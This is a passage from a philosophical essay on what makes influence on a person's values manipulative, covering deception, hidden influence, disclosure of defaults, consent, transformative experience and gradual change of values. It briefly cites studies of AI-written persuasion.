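Much of what Irving might do to Tonya, such as nagging or sulking, has little to do with biases of this kind, because it doesn't rely on errors in how she handles information. The philosopher Joel Rudinow offered a broader idea in 1978. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he first proposed that manipulators use deception or pressure, or play on a supposed weakness. He then decided that pressure is manipulative only when the manipulator aims it at a weakness he thinks will leave the target unable to resist. His final definition therefore mentions only deception and "playing upon a supposed weakness".

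The word "supposed" means that the definition covers failed attempts. If Irving thinks that Tonya can't bear disapproval and threatens her with it, he has attempted to manipulate her even if she turns out not to mind. The definition also fits the teenager who openly nags for a phone, since he relies on his mother getting tired before he does. Rudinow lists deception separately, so the definition also covers the dishonest car dealer, whose customer need not have any weakness except a normal willingness to believe people.

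However, being unable to resist is a strict condition. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, in their 1986 history of informed consent, describe a doctor who makes clear that he or she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that he needs it, but he takes it to stay on good terms. He could have refused, though it would have been awkward. They count this as manipulation, which seems right, so weaknesses should include whatever makes refusal unreasonably hard.

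It is also hard to say what counts as a weakness. In another of Sunstein's cases, a father who wants his adult child to visit points out that he raised the child for years, that it wasn't always fun, and that he may not live much longer. All of this may be true. He is appealing to a sense of obligation that most of us admire if the child has ignored him for years, but exploiting a tendency to feel guilty too easily if the child came last week. Telling the two apart requires a view of how much guilt is fitting, which is as open to dispute as how much pity a pig deserves. Peer pressure raises the same problem, since caring what one's friends think is a weakness in some situations and good sense in others.

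Robert Noggle has recently argued that pressure works by inducing a particular mistake, akrasia, which means acting against one's own better judgement. This fits a mother who has decided that her son is too young for a phone, buys him one after his fortieth request, and regrets it that evening. She might instead conclude, quite sensibly, that ending the requests is worth the price of a phone. She would then have made no mistake, but many of us would still say that her son had manipulated her.

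Another suggestion, from Michael Cholbi, is that manipulators exploit ego depletion, the supposed tendency of self-control to weaken with use. However, when 23 laboratories tested a standard version of the effect in 2016, they found almost nothing. Ego depletion seems to explain why nagging works on some parents, but given this result, nagging may work in some other way.

### From a choice to a value

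All these tactics produce choices. The mother who buys the phone may care as much as ever about keeping her son away from screens, and the patient who consents because of how the choice was framed still wants to live. Biases and pressure can change someone's values only if the choices they produce somehow go on to affect those values.

Habit is the simplest of these mechanisms. People who repeat an action in the same circumstances come to do it without thinking. In 2010, Phillippa Lally and colleagues asked volunteers to take up a daily behaviour, such as eating a piece of fruit with lunch. They estimated that the behaviour typically took about 66 days to become as automatic as it would get, though this varied widely between people. But a habit isn't yet a value, since someone can eat an apple every day without caring about health, or keep going to church after losing her faith. Habit can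 still lead to a value, because a person who keeps doing something may discover something in it to care about.

People may also infer their values from what they do, according to the psychologist Daryl Bem's self-perception theory. A resident who never opted out of clean energy might notice it on her bill and conclude that she must care about the climate. In the best-known supporting experiment, from 1966, Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser found that householders who had agreed to a small request were much more likely to agree later to put a large, ugly road-safety sign in their front gardens. Later meta-analyses found a much smaller average effect. The experiment also measured what people agreed to do, not what they valued, and self-perception is only one explanation of why they agreed.

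People may also change their attitudes to justify what they have done. In 1959, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had students do an extremely dull task and then paid them either one dollar or twenty to tell the next participant that it was enjoyable. The students who received one dollar later rated the task as more enjoyable than those who received twenty. Festinger thought they had no good excuse for the lie and felt better if it was nearly true.

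Attempts to replicate this research have had mixed results. In 2024, David Vaidis and colleagues published a study in which 39 laboratories tested a later version of the experiment on almost 5,000 participants. In this version, people write an essay against their own opinion. The theory predicts that their attitudes will shift more when they feel free to refuse, because they then have more to justify. The laboratories found no such difference, but people who had written against their own opinion ended up closer to the essay's position than people who had written about something neutral. So acting as if they hold a view may well move people towards it, but perhaps not because they need to justify themselves.

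The 39 laboratories' failure to find that difference weakens the case that subtle influence changes people's values more than open pressure does. Both Bem's theory and Festinger's predict that it would. A boy whose friends openly bully him into smoking has an obvious explanation of why he smoked, so he has less reason to start thinking of himself as a smoker than a boy who barely noticed a gentle push. The prediction is plausible and, if true, would explain why subtle tactics seem more sinister than nagging.

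None of these experiments followed anyone long enough to show a change in a lasting, general concern. They mostly measured opinions about a task or a policy within the hour. The claim that biased choices add up to new values therefore rests mainly on everyday observation. Most of us know someone who took a job for the money and came to share the firm's outlook. Such cases are some evidence for the claim, but they don't show how much of the change was due to the bias.

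Biases can also affect what people care about without passing through a choice. Levy notes that striking events come to mind easily, which leads people to overestimate the risk of terrorism and to support restrictions on civil liberties that the real risk doesn't justify. At first this is only a false belief about danger. After years of alarming news, though, someone may rank security above liberty even when nobody is in danger, and correcting the statistics may no longer change her mind. Finley's obsession with jazz may have begun in a similar way. (Advertisers hope for something like this when they pair a brand with attractive images, and designers of AI systems can learn which weaknesses hold a particular user's attention.)

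### Using a bias to keep a value

Exploiting a bias does not seem to be sufficient for manipulation, since it can help people live by values they already hold. One example is Save More Tomorrow, a pension scheme that *Do People Like Nudges?* (Sunstein, 2019) counts as a nudge. Many employees think they ought to save more but dislike seeing their pay go down. The scheme lets them commit in advance to saving more when they get a raise, so their take-home pay never falls. It uses their dislike of losses, and probably their reluctance to change an arrangement once it is running, to counter their habit of putting off saving. An employee who understands all this and signs up has no grounds for complaint. She is using the scheme as a commitment device, an arrangement that makes it harder to give in to temptation later.

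A bias can even help people to reason. Levy's *Nudges in a post-truth world* defends "nudges to reason", which make people more responsive to genuine evidence. For example, an animal charity could ask a farmer to describe factory farming to a rural audience that might dismiss equally good evidence from someone else. The philosopher Geoff Keeling objected that Levy had not shown that such nudges respect autonomy. Levy replied in *Nudges to reason* (2017) that the objection shows at most that they may threaten autonomy when people use them in certain ways. That seems fair, since the farmer's audience can still dispute everything he says, and the charity has only made them more likely to listen.

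Exploiting a bias isn't necessarily innocent when it serves a value the target already holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of the Irving story in which Tonya has autonomously decided to leave an abusive partner but is now tempted to go back. Irving manipulates her into staying away. He is supporting her own decision, but an honest way to help would still have been better. Suppose he does this by bringing up only the most frightening memories, knowing that vivid examples will outweigh everything else. If Tonya had asked him weeks earlier to do that whenever she wavered, he would be acting as her commitment device. The two cases involve the same bias and the same value, and differ in whether she asked him to do it.

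## Deception and hidden influence

Everything that Irving reminds Tonya of really happened. If he had invented a story about her partner, the lie would explain her complaint without a theory of biases. Philosophers have made three different claims about manipulation and deceit. The narrowest is that manipulators give their targets false beliefs. A broader claim is that they give their targets faulty attitudes of any kind, including desires and emotions. The third is that manipulation is influence that the target doesn't notice, whether or not it leaves the target with a faulty attitude. These claims are easy to confuse because a skilled liar usually does all three things at once.

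### How a lie changes a value

The stock example of manipulation is Iago in Shakespeare's *Othello*, a play that Jongepier and Klenk call a paradigmatic case in *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*. Iago convinces his general, Othello, that Othello's wife, Desdemona, is sleeping with a lieutenant named Cassio. He drops hints, asks leading questions, and gets her handkerchief into Cassio's possession. Othello kills her. Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, remarks that Iago manages this without lying outright. That is true of much of what Iago does, but he also lies about hearing Cassio talk about Desdemona in his sleep.

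Iago changes how Othello feels about Desdemona, but not what Othello values. Othello cared about honour and fidelity from the start, and Iago relies on this. The change in feeling lasts only as long as Othello believes the lie. When Iago's wife reveals the truth about the handkerchief, Othello's love returns at once, but he has already killed Desdemona. Lies often redirect concerns that the target already has, just as the dealer's lie about the brakes used the buyer's concern for safety.

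A lie changes someone's values when they keep the new concern after they stop believing the lie. Suppose a mother tells her son that his dead father was a brave soldier, and the boy grows up admiring courage. At twenty he learns that his father deserted. By then he has friends who admire courage too, and he can remember times when he was glad of his own, so he values it as much as ever. He can fairly complain about the lie, but it is less clear that he can complain about valuing courage. His mother manipulated him, however kindly, if she lied to make him brave. If she only wanted to spare him shame, she deceived him but did not intend to change what he valued.

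The political theorist Robert Goodin made deception part of the definition of manipulation in 1980. According to Noggle's *Manipulation in Politics* (2021), Goodin's test is whether the influence is deceptive and whether it goes against the target's "putative will", meaning what the target would have decided without it. When the influence is on values, the second condition excludes almost nothing. If a friend's honest enthusiasm gets Daniel to like jazz, that also goes against his putative will, because he would otherwise have stayed bored by it. The test therefore depends almost entirely on deception, and some manipulation isn't deceptive. Noggle gives the example of Jim Jones's sect, the People's Temple, which exploited people's tendency to do what everyone around them is doing. Jones also staged fake healings, but a newcomer who saw hundreds of people singing and giving away their money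 was not wrong about what they were doing.

### Faulty attitudes of every kind

In his 1996 paper, Noggle agrees that manipulators lead people astray but doesn't limit this to false beliefs. He compares beliefs, desires and emotions to levers that one person can adjust in another. Each lever has an ideal setting, and manipulating someone means trying to move a lever away from that setting.

Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to them only when they are also relevant. Red herrings violate these standards, as does a charity that describes its good cause but leaves out that most of the money goes on overheads, including large salaries for administrators and fund-raisers.

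A person's desires should match what they think they have most reason to do. When Satan reminds the fasting Christ that he is hungry and could turn stones into bread, he says nothing false, but he is trying to make Christ's desire for food stronger than Christ thinks it should be. According to an old story, the psychologist B. F. Skinner's students paid attention only when he moved towards the door, until he was lecturing from the hallway. They had given him a desire to move there without any reason to think the hallway was a good place to lecture.

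Emotions should suit the facts and draw attention to what matters most. Suppose Jack wants to spend the holidays with his own family. He knows Jill gives in more easily when she is anxious, so he reminds her that her employer may soon lay people off. Her anxiety is reasonable, but it has no bearing on where they should spend the holidays.

On this account, whether a technique is manipulative depends on the direction in which the influencer wants to move the target. Someone who describes starving children in vivid detail, hoping the listener will feel as sad as the facts warrant, is not manipulating anyone. Nor is a psychologist who uses conditioning to help a patient want what the patient already thinks she has reason to want. The account has an advantage over the view that all non-rational influence is manipulative, because it explains why so much emotional moral persuasion is innocent.

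Claudia Mills had similarly proposed in 1995 that a manipulator knowingly offers "bad reasons, disguised as good". This fits a recruiter who presents the members' happiness as proof of the sect's doctrine, knowing that it isn't. But as Noggle points out, it leaves out a man who sulks until his friend gives in, since he isn't offering reasons at all. Anne Barnhill's 2014 version is closer to Noggle's but adds that falling short of the ideal is typically, or probably in the circumstances, against the target's own interest. This condition is hard to apply when the influence is on values. Suppose a preacher makes a banker feel far guiltier about her salary than she should, and she gives most of it away and is happier than ever. Whether this was in her interest depends partly on whether we judge by her earlier values or her new ones.

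Noggle's account had difficulty with nagging and emotional blackmail, because people who give in to them may have no faulty attitude. He responded with the Mistake Account, which he proposed in 2020 and developed in a 2025 book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as the view that manipulation is influence that works by inducing a mistake, either a faulty attitude or a weak-willed choice. A mother who gives in to nagging, buys her child a phone and regrets it has made the second kind of mistake. But weakness of will helps to explain choices more than values, because a person who acts against her better judgement still has that judgement. If years of giving in persuade the mother that phones are good for children, she is no longer weak-willed, and whether she was manipulated depends again on whether her new attitude is faulty.

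Some targets don't seem to make either kind of mistake. In a case from *Interpersonal Manipulation*, a politician makes sexist remarks because he expects his opponents' anger to rally his own supporters. He uses his opponents even though they are right to be angry and perhaps right to say so.

### Whose standard makes a value faulty?

Noggle's list of ideals does not include one for values. The closest is the ideal for desires, but a desire meets it just by agreeing with what the person thinks she has reason to do. Suppose a sect changes a recruit's desires and her beliefs about her reasons together, so that she thinks she has most reason to obey the leader and wants above all to obey him. Her desires meet the ideal, so anyone who thinks she has gone wrong needs a standard for the value itself.

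We can't judge the influence by her current standard, because the sect has changed it, or by her old one, because it would have counted against many changes that did her good. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, adds that relying on the target's standard fails to protect people who are already vulnerable. If a woman has always believed she deserves blame, a husband who plays on her guilt only makes her feel what she thinks she ought to feel.

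Noggle chose the influencer's standard, partly because of the parallel with lying. He also argued that it makes little sense to forbid manipulation unless people can tell when they are doing it. We can usually tell what we think would be ideal for someone else, even though we can't be certain we're right.

A drawback of this account is that a sincere recruiter would not count as a manipulator, and neither would the leaders of Elsa's cult. Noggle accepts this result in a similar case. He says that a sincere racist who stirs up racial fears is not a manipulator, but may be worse than someone who only pretends to be racist, because he really holds those views.

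Recruiters probably escape the charge of manipulation less often than this suggests. A recruiter may believe the doctrine and still tell newcomers that they are coming to a free meditation class. He knows that this is false, so he has manipulated them by his own standard. Dunstan (2023), in *Manipulation and Influence*, describes a television minister who has preached for ten years that the world is about to end, and who sells emergency food and shelters on the same programme. She may sincerely believe that the world is ending but be less sincere about the shelters. Dunstan also wants to extend Noggle's account to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, which is talk by people who don't care whether it is true. That would include the minister if she has never asked herself whether she believes her own sermons.

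Thoroughly sincere people still don't count as manipulative on Noggle's account, and Werner gives an extreme example. Egon values only the satisfaction of his own desires, and believes that the ideal state for other people is whatever suits him. He lies to them and plays on their feelings, but never to move them away from what he considers ideal for them, so on Noggle's account his selfish schemes are never manipulative. As Werner says, the more self-centred people's ideas about others are, the less often they will count as manipulative under this account, which seems the wrong way round.

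Judging influence by the influencer's own standard can also lead us to call innocent influence manipulation. Werner imagines a racist school principal who thinks a pupil from an oppressed group should stay uneducated, but who once encourages her out of professional habit. Noggle could reply that the principal isn't trying to influence her. That reply would be harder to give if the influence were deliberate. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn is sure that helping the runaway slave Jim is wicked. Suppose Huck set out to make another boy care about Jim by talking truthfully about how much Jim misses his children. By his own standard, Huck would be corrupting the boy, but hardly anyone else would call it manipulation.

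An objective standard, which Jason Hanna defends, gives better answers here. Egon manipulates people because what he wants them to believe and feel is bad for them, and Huck doesn't because Jim deserves the boy's concern. But applying this standard to values requires knowing which values are bad. People can be sure that racial contempt and a love of cruelty are bad without having a complete theory of ethics. In the case of the student who came home caring more about equality and less about family loyalty, though, people disagree about whether the change was bad. An objective standard is therefore most useful where nearly everyone already agrees. Werner also objects that if two people sincerely agreed, after serious reflection, that a change would be good for one of them, the other would still be a manipulator if both turned out to be wrong. For example, an abbot who patiently explained his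 way of life to a willing novice would have manipulated him if that way of life was a mistake.

In 2018 Noggle suggested using both standards. We would use a person's own ideals to decide whether that person is guilty of acting manipulatively, and objective ideals to decide questions of public policy, such as whether hospitals may nudge their patients. Werner objects that this leaves the two uses of "manipulative" with no systematic connection. Policies about values raise a further difficulty, because the government would need an official view of which values are faulty, and citizens disagree about that.

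A more promising reply is that the fault lies in what leads a person to hold the value. Werner notes that Noggle's later work mentions ideals for the mental process that produces an emotion, and we could try applying similar ideals to values. Suppose the recruiter knows that the recruit obeys mainly because she is exhausted and afraid of losing her new friends. If he would think these poor grounds for devotion to any other leader, he is leading her astray by his own standard, even if he is right that she should be devoted to this one. This test requires some view of what counts as a good ground for caring about something, but not a settled ethics. It would still fail to identify Egon as a manipulator if his ideas about good grounds were as selfish as his other views. But there are probably few people like him, and many recruiters would probably be uncomfortable if they had to describe their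 methods.

### Influence that nobody notices

If manipulation doesn't have to produce anything faulty, we don't need a standard for what counts as faulty. In 2019 Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defined manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't consciously aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. On this definition, someone could manipulate a person into being kind. The political theorist Alan Ware had offered a similar definition in 1981. As Noggle reports it, a manipulator changes, among other things, the target's "tastes, lifestyle, values" by limiting or structuring the target's alternatives. The target doesn't know about this or doesn't understand it, and we would normally hold the manipulator responsible for the results.

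The idea is attractive because people can't examine an influence they haven't noticed. Values are especially vulnerable to hidden influence, since they tend to change slowly. Finley could see each jazz video, but not how the recommender system chose them or that there was anything to resist.

However, most innocent influence on values is also slow and largely unnoticed. Few people could explain how they came to care about punctuality. Their parents may have encouraged it for years, through praise and bedtime stories, without ever telling them that they were trying to instil it. Counting this as manipulation would make much of ordinary upbringing manipulative.

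The definition also leaves out open pressure. Werner notes that Susser and his co-authors would rather count open cases as persuasion, perhaps by bad reasons, or as coercion. That fits some cases, such as the husband in *Interpersonal Manipulation* who comes close to coercing his wife by telling her he will hurt himself unless she eats the meal he has cooked. It doesn't fit others. In one of Noggle's examples, Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing a restaurant. It is Gretel's turn and she wants Lebanese food, so Hansel, who wants Chinese, sulks. He isn't giving her a reason, and she remains free to insist.

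Open pressure can also change values. Dunstan describes a boy called Smith, whose school in a totalitarian state makes pupils recite slogans praising the ruling party. He grows up proud of his country and eager to support the party. Any pupil over about ten could work out what the slogans are for. Susser and his co-authors could say that the school coerced Smith, and it certainly forced him to recite. But no threat made him feel proud, and his pride is what most needs explaining.

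Some philosophers have therefore suggested that manipulators hide the intention behind their influence. Belohrad (2019) argues in *The Nature and Moral Status of Manipulation* that manipulation essentially involves deception about the manipulator's intentions. Gregory Whitfield's (2020) definition requires methods that obscure the influencer's intentions and make them deniable. These accounts can explain why people sometimes object to an influence they had noticed. Suppose a neighbour invites a lonely widower to dinner every Sunday, and he gradually becomes attached to her church. He knows that her friendship has changed him. If he then finds his name on a list of people she has been asked to convert, he will see the dinners differently.

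When Hansel sulks, he may well be acting more hurt than he feels, and Werner reads Marcia Baron as arguing that a very small amount of dishonesty can be enough to make a display of emotion manipulative. But the teenager who nags for a phone wants what he says he wants, and boys who push a friend to smoke don't hide their aim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is doubtful that such tactics work, or count as manipulation, only when the people who use them could plausibly deny what they are trying to do. So a hidden intention isn't necessary for manipulation either, though it is often a good reason to complain.

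### Telling people about the influence

If hidden influences worked only because they were hidden, telling people about them would make them harmless. Researchers have tested this, mostly with defaults.

In 2015 George Loewenstein and colleagues asked people to fill in a hypothetical advance directive, a document that states which medical treatments someone would want if they became too ill to say. Some forms came with the options for prolonging life already ticked, and others with the options for comfort. The researchers told some participants about the defaults before they filled in the form, and told others afterwards and let them revise their answers. The defaults still influenced what people chose. These choices had no consequences, which may have made people less careful.

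In a laboratory experiment that Hendrik Bruns and colleagues published in 2018, participants could give part of €10 in real money towards reducing carbon emissions. Some saw a default donation of €8 on the screen, which raised donations. The researchers told some participants that the default might influence them, told others its purpose, and told a third group both. None of these notices significantly changed the default's effect.

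In 2016, Mary Steffel and colleagues found that consumers thought disclosed defaults were more ethical than undisclosed ones but were just as influenced by them, apparently because they didn't know how to correct for the influence. This explanation is plausible, since someone who reads that a suggested donation may affect her still has to guess what she would have given without it.

In a 2022 review, Denise de Ridder, Floor Kroese and Laurens van Gestel similarly concluded that nudges in general seemed to work about as well when people were aware of them. People's existing preferences did matter, and the reviewers concluded that a nudge can't get people to do something they don't want to do. If that is right, a single nudge, open or hidden, is unlikely to overturn a value that someone already holds firmly.

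Disclosure sometimes weakens an influence. In 2003 Wendy Wood and Jeffrey Quinn pooled experiments on forewarning and found that people who knew someone was about to try to persuade them were generally less persuaded by the message. In 2020 Martin Eisend and colleagues pooled experiments on labels for sponsored content and found that the labels made people think somewhat less well of the brand. This may be because the warnings gave people a reason for distrust. The word "sponsored" implies that somebody paid for the praise, whereas a notice that a default is meant to increase climate donations reveals a purpose many people share.

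Telling people that an AI system wrote a message may not make it less persuasive. In 2025 Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. They told some participants that an AI system had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The messages moved people's views by almost ten percentage points on average. About 95% of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how far people changed their minds or how accurate they thought the message was.

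Esther Boissin and colleagues found much the same with conversations, also in 2025. An AI system talked with 955 people who each held a conspiracy theory or another unfounded belief, and argued against it. It reduced their confidence about equally whether the researchers had described it as an AI tool or a human expert.

These studies don't show that the participants were manipulated despite the labels. The participants could read and judge the arguments, and a good argument is no worse because a machine wrote it. The labels revealed only who had written the arguments, not what anyone hoped to achieve with them, so they didn't remove the kind of secrecy that Belohrad and Whitfield have in mind. Both studies also measured opinions about particular claims or policies, not lasting concerns.

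Still, the experiments show that an open influence can work just as well as a hidden one. This commits defenders of the hidden-influence view to the odd claim that a default stops being manipulative once there is a notice next to it, even if everyone chooses exactly as before. They can fairly reply that they object to keeping people uninformed, not to the size of the effect. But Steffel's consumers were still partly uninformed, since they knew about the default but couldn't tell how it was affecting them. A notice also gives people the chance to object, but someone who reads it and carries on filling in the form has not obviously agreed to anything.

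## Lack of consent

According to the fourth criterion, influence on a person's values is manipulative if the person has not agreed to it. Consent plays the same role in surgery, where a patient who agreed to an operation can't complain that the surgeon cut him open, but a patient who wasn't asked can, even if the operation saved his life.

The best argument for the consent criterion starts from the right to decide what other people do to one's body. An adult can refuse a treatment that would help her, and she can volunteer for medical research that won't. Her values are at least as much her own as her body is, so it seems that she should have the same right to decide whether other people may change them. The criterion also gives a simple explanation of why it was wrong to brainwash Beth into working hard, which is that she didn't consent.

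### What the person agrees to

Medical ethicists usually consider consent valid only if the patient is competent (able to understand and make the decision), has and understands the relevant information, and consents voluntarily. Young children are not competent in this sense, so the consent criterion is hard to apply to their upbringing.

The last condition makes it circular to define manipulation as influence without valid consent, since most medical ethicists think that manipulation makes consent invalid. Suppose a recruiter flatters a newcomer until she signs a form agreeing to the sect's methods. Her signature is valid consent only if the flattery wasn't manipulative, which on this definition depends on whether she had consented to the flattery. A defender can break the circle by defining voluntary consent as consent without threats or lies, but then the newcomer's signature is valid.

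Whether influence is manipulative also depends on whether the person agreed to the method, the aim or the resulting values. A young man who joins the army agrees to a method, such as drill and early mornings, and to an aim, since he knows that the sergeants want to make him loyal to his unit. Two years later he may also despise his civilian friends as soft, which he never agreed to. If nobody was trying to make him contemptuous, it is hard to say that anyone manipulated him. By contrast, the recruiter who invites people to a free meditation class gets their agreement to the method but hides the aim. Consent to the aim therefore probably matters more than consent to the result in deciding whether someone was manipulated. But consent to the aim doesn't allow every method, so someone who asks a friend to help him become braver has not given the friend permission to drug him.

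### Influence nobody agreed to

A colleague argues over lunch, unprompted, that people on good salaries should give a tenth of their income to charity. One listener goes home annoyed, thinks about it for a month, and comes to care about strangers in distant countries. He didn't consent to this influence, but he has no grounds for complaint. A woman who comes to value patience after watching a friend nurse a dying parent has even less reason to complain, because the friend wasn't trying to influence her.

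Tacit consent may not distinguish ordinary conversation from a sect's influence on a newcomer. People who join a conversation arguably agree to hear arguments, though this is more plausible at lunch than at a sickbed. If joining in is enough for consent, a newcomer who stays for dinner with the sect has given it too.

A better reply is that people's consent is needed only for methods they can't assess as they go along. The listener can answer the colleague's argument, which he couldn't do with a drug. This seems right, but it makes consent secondary. The drug is suspect because it bypasses reasoning, and consent matters because it can excuse this, as it does when Tonya asks Irving to frighten her whenever she wavers. A refusal matters more than the absence of consent. If the listener says he doesn't want to discuss charity again and the colleague carries on every lunchtime, she wrongs him,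 though she probably isn't manipulating him.

Consent isn't sufficient either. Elsa may have freely chosen to attend her first meetings with the cult. *Unsavory Seduction and Manipulation*, a paper mainly about sex, lists methods that people object to in religious recruitment, including depriving recruits of sleep, separating them from anyone who might support them, and threatening to shun them. A recruit who agrees to a weekend in the country hasn't necessarily agreed to be treated in these ways.

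But suppose the sect is frank, and its consent form describes every method. The recruit reads it carefully and signs. By the third week she is exhausted, hasn't spoken to her sister since she arrived, and agrees to whatever the sect asks next. Consent normally includes the right to withdraw, as it does for volunteers in a medical trial, but she has agreed to methods that wear away her ability to use that right. Her signature weakens her complaint, since she knew what the methods were, but it would be odd to say she has none.

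### Agreeing to something unimaginable

The sect's form could describe its methods, but perhaps no form could tell her what it would be like to be a believer. The problem can be set out as an argument:

1. Consent to something is valid only if the person understands what they are agreeing to.
2. Nobody can understand certain experiences before having them.
3. Some changes of value come about through such experiences, and what it is like to live with the new value is a large part of what the person would be agreeing to.
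4. So nobody can validly consent to those changes beforehand.

The second premise comes from the philosopher L. A. Paul, who writes about decisions, not manipulation. On the standard model of rational choice, a person gives each possible outcome a value, multiplies it by the outcome's probability, and adds up the results for each option. Suppose a woman thinks she has an 80% chance of taking to motherhood. To finish the sum, she must know how good life as a devoted mother would be for her, and Paul thinks she can't find this out by imagining it. In *Reply to Symposiasts*, Paul (2019) calls the missing number "a hole where we'd normally plug in the value" of the experience.

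*Experience Transformation and Imagination* replies to Paul that uncertainty and the expectation of being transformed are a normal part of living, which is a good reason to doubt the first premise. Patients consent to major surgery without knowing what the recovery will feel like, and their consent seems valid as long as they realize this. Martin and Strudler (2012), in *Much Ado About Truth*, give the example of Columbus, who sailed west because his best evidence suggested he might reach India. He was wrong, but he knew he was gambling, and they think the choice was fully his own. So consent may require only that people know the main facts and roughly how much they don't know. Much consent would meet this standard, though people who agree to become someone whose life they can't picture are still agreeing to very little in particular.

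Callard defends people who work towards a value they only dimly grasp, and her defence suggests an answer to Paul. Her example in *Proleptic Reasons* (2016) is someone who knows that her appreciation of classical music is defective and sets out to improve it. Callard calls her reasons "proleptic", meaning roughly that they anticipate a value she can't yet fully see. They combine something that already appeals to her, perhaps her admiration for a teacher, with the value she hopes to reach. Would-be parents are similar. Thomason, reviewing Callard's book *Aspiration* under the same title, writes that they "don't walk a cliff". They fantasise about parenthood and spend time with other people's children, and they decide to go ahead somewhere in the middle of a longer change. Another review titled *Aspiration*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, describes Callard as rejecting the idea that the transformation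 follows by itself from a single decision.

If she is right, the argument wrongly treats consent as something a person gives once, in advance. The music student agrees to one term at a time. She knows little when she agrees to the first, but each term gives her a better idea of what she would be agreeing to next.

*Eros, Interest, and Partiality* objects that Callard's aspirants have no actual desire to do what they are doing, only an intellectual respect for it. Many people do come to love music because a song delights them, with no thought of improving themselves. A bigger limitation here is that Callard's reply covers only people who are looking for the new value, and neither Finley nor the woman at the sickbed was. A sect can also supply the inkling of a new value by hinting at a peace that only members know. "You can't understand it until you've joined" may be true of a good monastery,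 but a bad one would tell visitors the same thing. The difference is probably that the music student, unlike the sect's recruit, can discover along the way that the pursuit has nothing to offer.

### One pill at a time

Someone who consents to a change in stages can still end up with values they would have refused at the start. The blogger Scott Alexander illustrates this in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*. Gandhi is offered $1 million to take a pill that will turn him into an unstoppable murderer. He refuses, because he doesn't want anyone to die. Then he is offered $1 million to take a pill that will lower his reluctance to kill by just 1%. A man with 99% of Gandhi's reluctance isn't likely to hurt anybody, and the money could save lives, so he accepts, and the next day he gets the same offer again.

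Suppose that at every stage Gandhi is comfortable with losing at most five more percentage points of his original reluctance. At the start, he would want to take five pills, collect $5 million, and stop at 95%. But once he is at 95%, he is comfortable with dropping to 90%, and at 90% he is comfortable with 85%. After twenty rounds of five pills, he has $100 million and no reluctance to kill anyone. The result is similar if each pill instead removes 1% of his remaining reluctance. He never reaches zero, but after 69 pills he has less than half of his original reluctance.

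All of these consents look valid. Gandhi is competent, he knows exactly what each pill does, and nobody threatens him.

Perhaps Gandhi didn't know that more offers would follow. If the buyer planned the whole series and mentioned only the first pill, Gandhi can complain about that. But he might have foreseen the later offers and trusted himself to stop at 95%. Or a hundred strangers, each unaware of the others, might have offered him one pill each. In that case, he would become just as dangerous without anyone having manipulated him.

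Another suggestion is that only the consent of the original Gandhi, who would have refused the end of the series, should count. This rules out too much. Suppose an ambitious lawyer takes on one poor client for free, then several, and ten years later earns a quarter of what she used to and doesn't mind. She would have turned this life down if someone had described it to her at the start. Few people would say anyone had wronged her. Her case has the same structure as Gandhi's, and the obvious difference is that her new values are good and his are terrible. That is a judgement about the content of the values, which a consent test was supposed to let us avoid.

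Alexander's remedy is for Gandhi to commit himself in advance. He could give his most valuable possessions to a friend, who would destroy them if he took more than five pills. At 95% he will wish he had set the limit at 90%, and the threat of losing his possessions must still be enough to stop him. This method works only for people who foresee the gradual change in their values, and it protects bad values as well as good ones. The lawyer could have used it to make sure she never took on a second poor client.

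### Being able to stop

Ammann's proposal doesn't require a decisive moment of consent. On her view, a change of values is legitimate to the extent that the person determines it for themselves and remains able to slow, stop or redirect it. This report calls the second condition course-correction. Nobody has to foresee the result, so the test avoids most of the difficulty Paul raises. It also explains why Elsa's free choice to attend the first meetings didn't settle whether her change of values was legitimate. Legitimacy on this view comes in degrees, which suits a case like Finley's.

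*Unsavory Seduction and Manipulation* defends a similar principle, that people should not threaten others' capacity to revise or keep their motives based on reflection. The paper treats this as one of several moral constraints that people must sometimes trade off against one another. It seems sensible to treat Ammann's test the same way.

Gandhi is a difficult case for Ammann's view because he can stop whenever he likes. The pills don't damage his reasoning and nobody makes him take the next one, but each pill makes him care less about the thing that would have made him stop. Ammann could reply that being able to correct a change includes keeping enough of one's old concerns to notice that something is going wrong. Gandhi has plenty of them at 95% and very few at 20%. This reply is probably right, but the lawyer lost some of her old concerns too, so deciding how many of them a person must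 keep takes judgement.

The person must also be realistically able to stop the influence. A sect member whose job, housing and friends all depend on the sect can't easily leave, even if its doors are never locked.

Some changes can't be interrupted halfway. One reader of Ammann's essay compared them to crossing a hanging bridge on which it is dangerous to stop in the middle. The person might have every reason to cross, and might approve of crossing both now and with better knowledge, and yet the test counts against it. Parenthood is like this, since a couple can't have half a child and see how it goes. (So is a dose of a psychedelic drug, which runs its course over several hours even if the patient gave informed consent.)

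Ammann found the objection partly persuasive and agreed that people may be better off if they can bind themselves to continue something for a while. But she was wary of relying on what a better-informed version of the person would want, because there may be several such versions and we don't know what any of them would say. She accepted that her test would sometimes rule out good changes, such as pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful but gave them no way to back out.

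That answer is convincing about the button, which one person would be pressing for everybody else, but less so about the couple. If they have thought about it for years and taken honest advice, they have no complaint against a friend who encouraged them. It seems better to say that people need more control beforehand when they can't steer a change once it has started, and that their advance consent matters more the harder the change is to reverse.

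Advance consent is weakest when an experience can't be undone and nobody can imagine it beforehand. The most an honest friend can do for a couple who are thinking of having a child is to tell them that they won't know what being parents is like until they are, and that they can't undo it then. If they go ahead, they are knowingly taking a risk. A friend who assures them that they will hardly notice the difference deprives them of the chance to make that choice knowing the risk.

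### What lovers put up with

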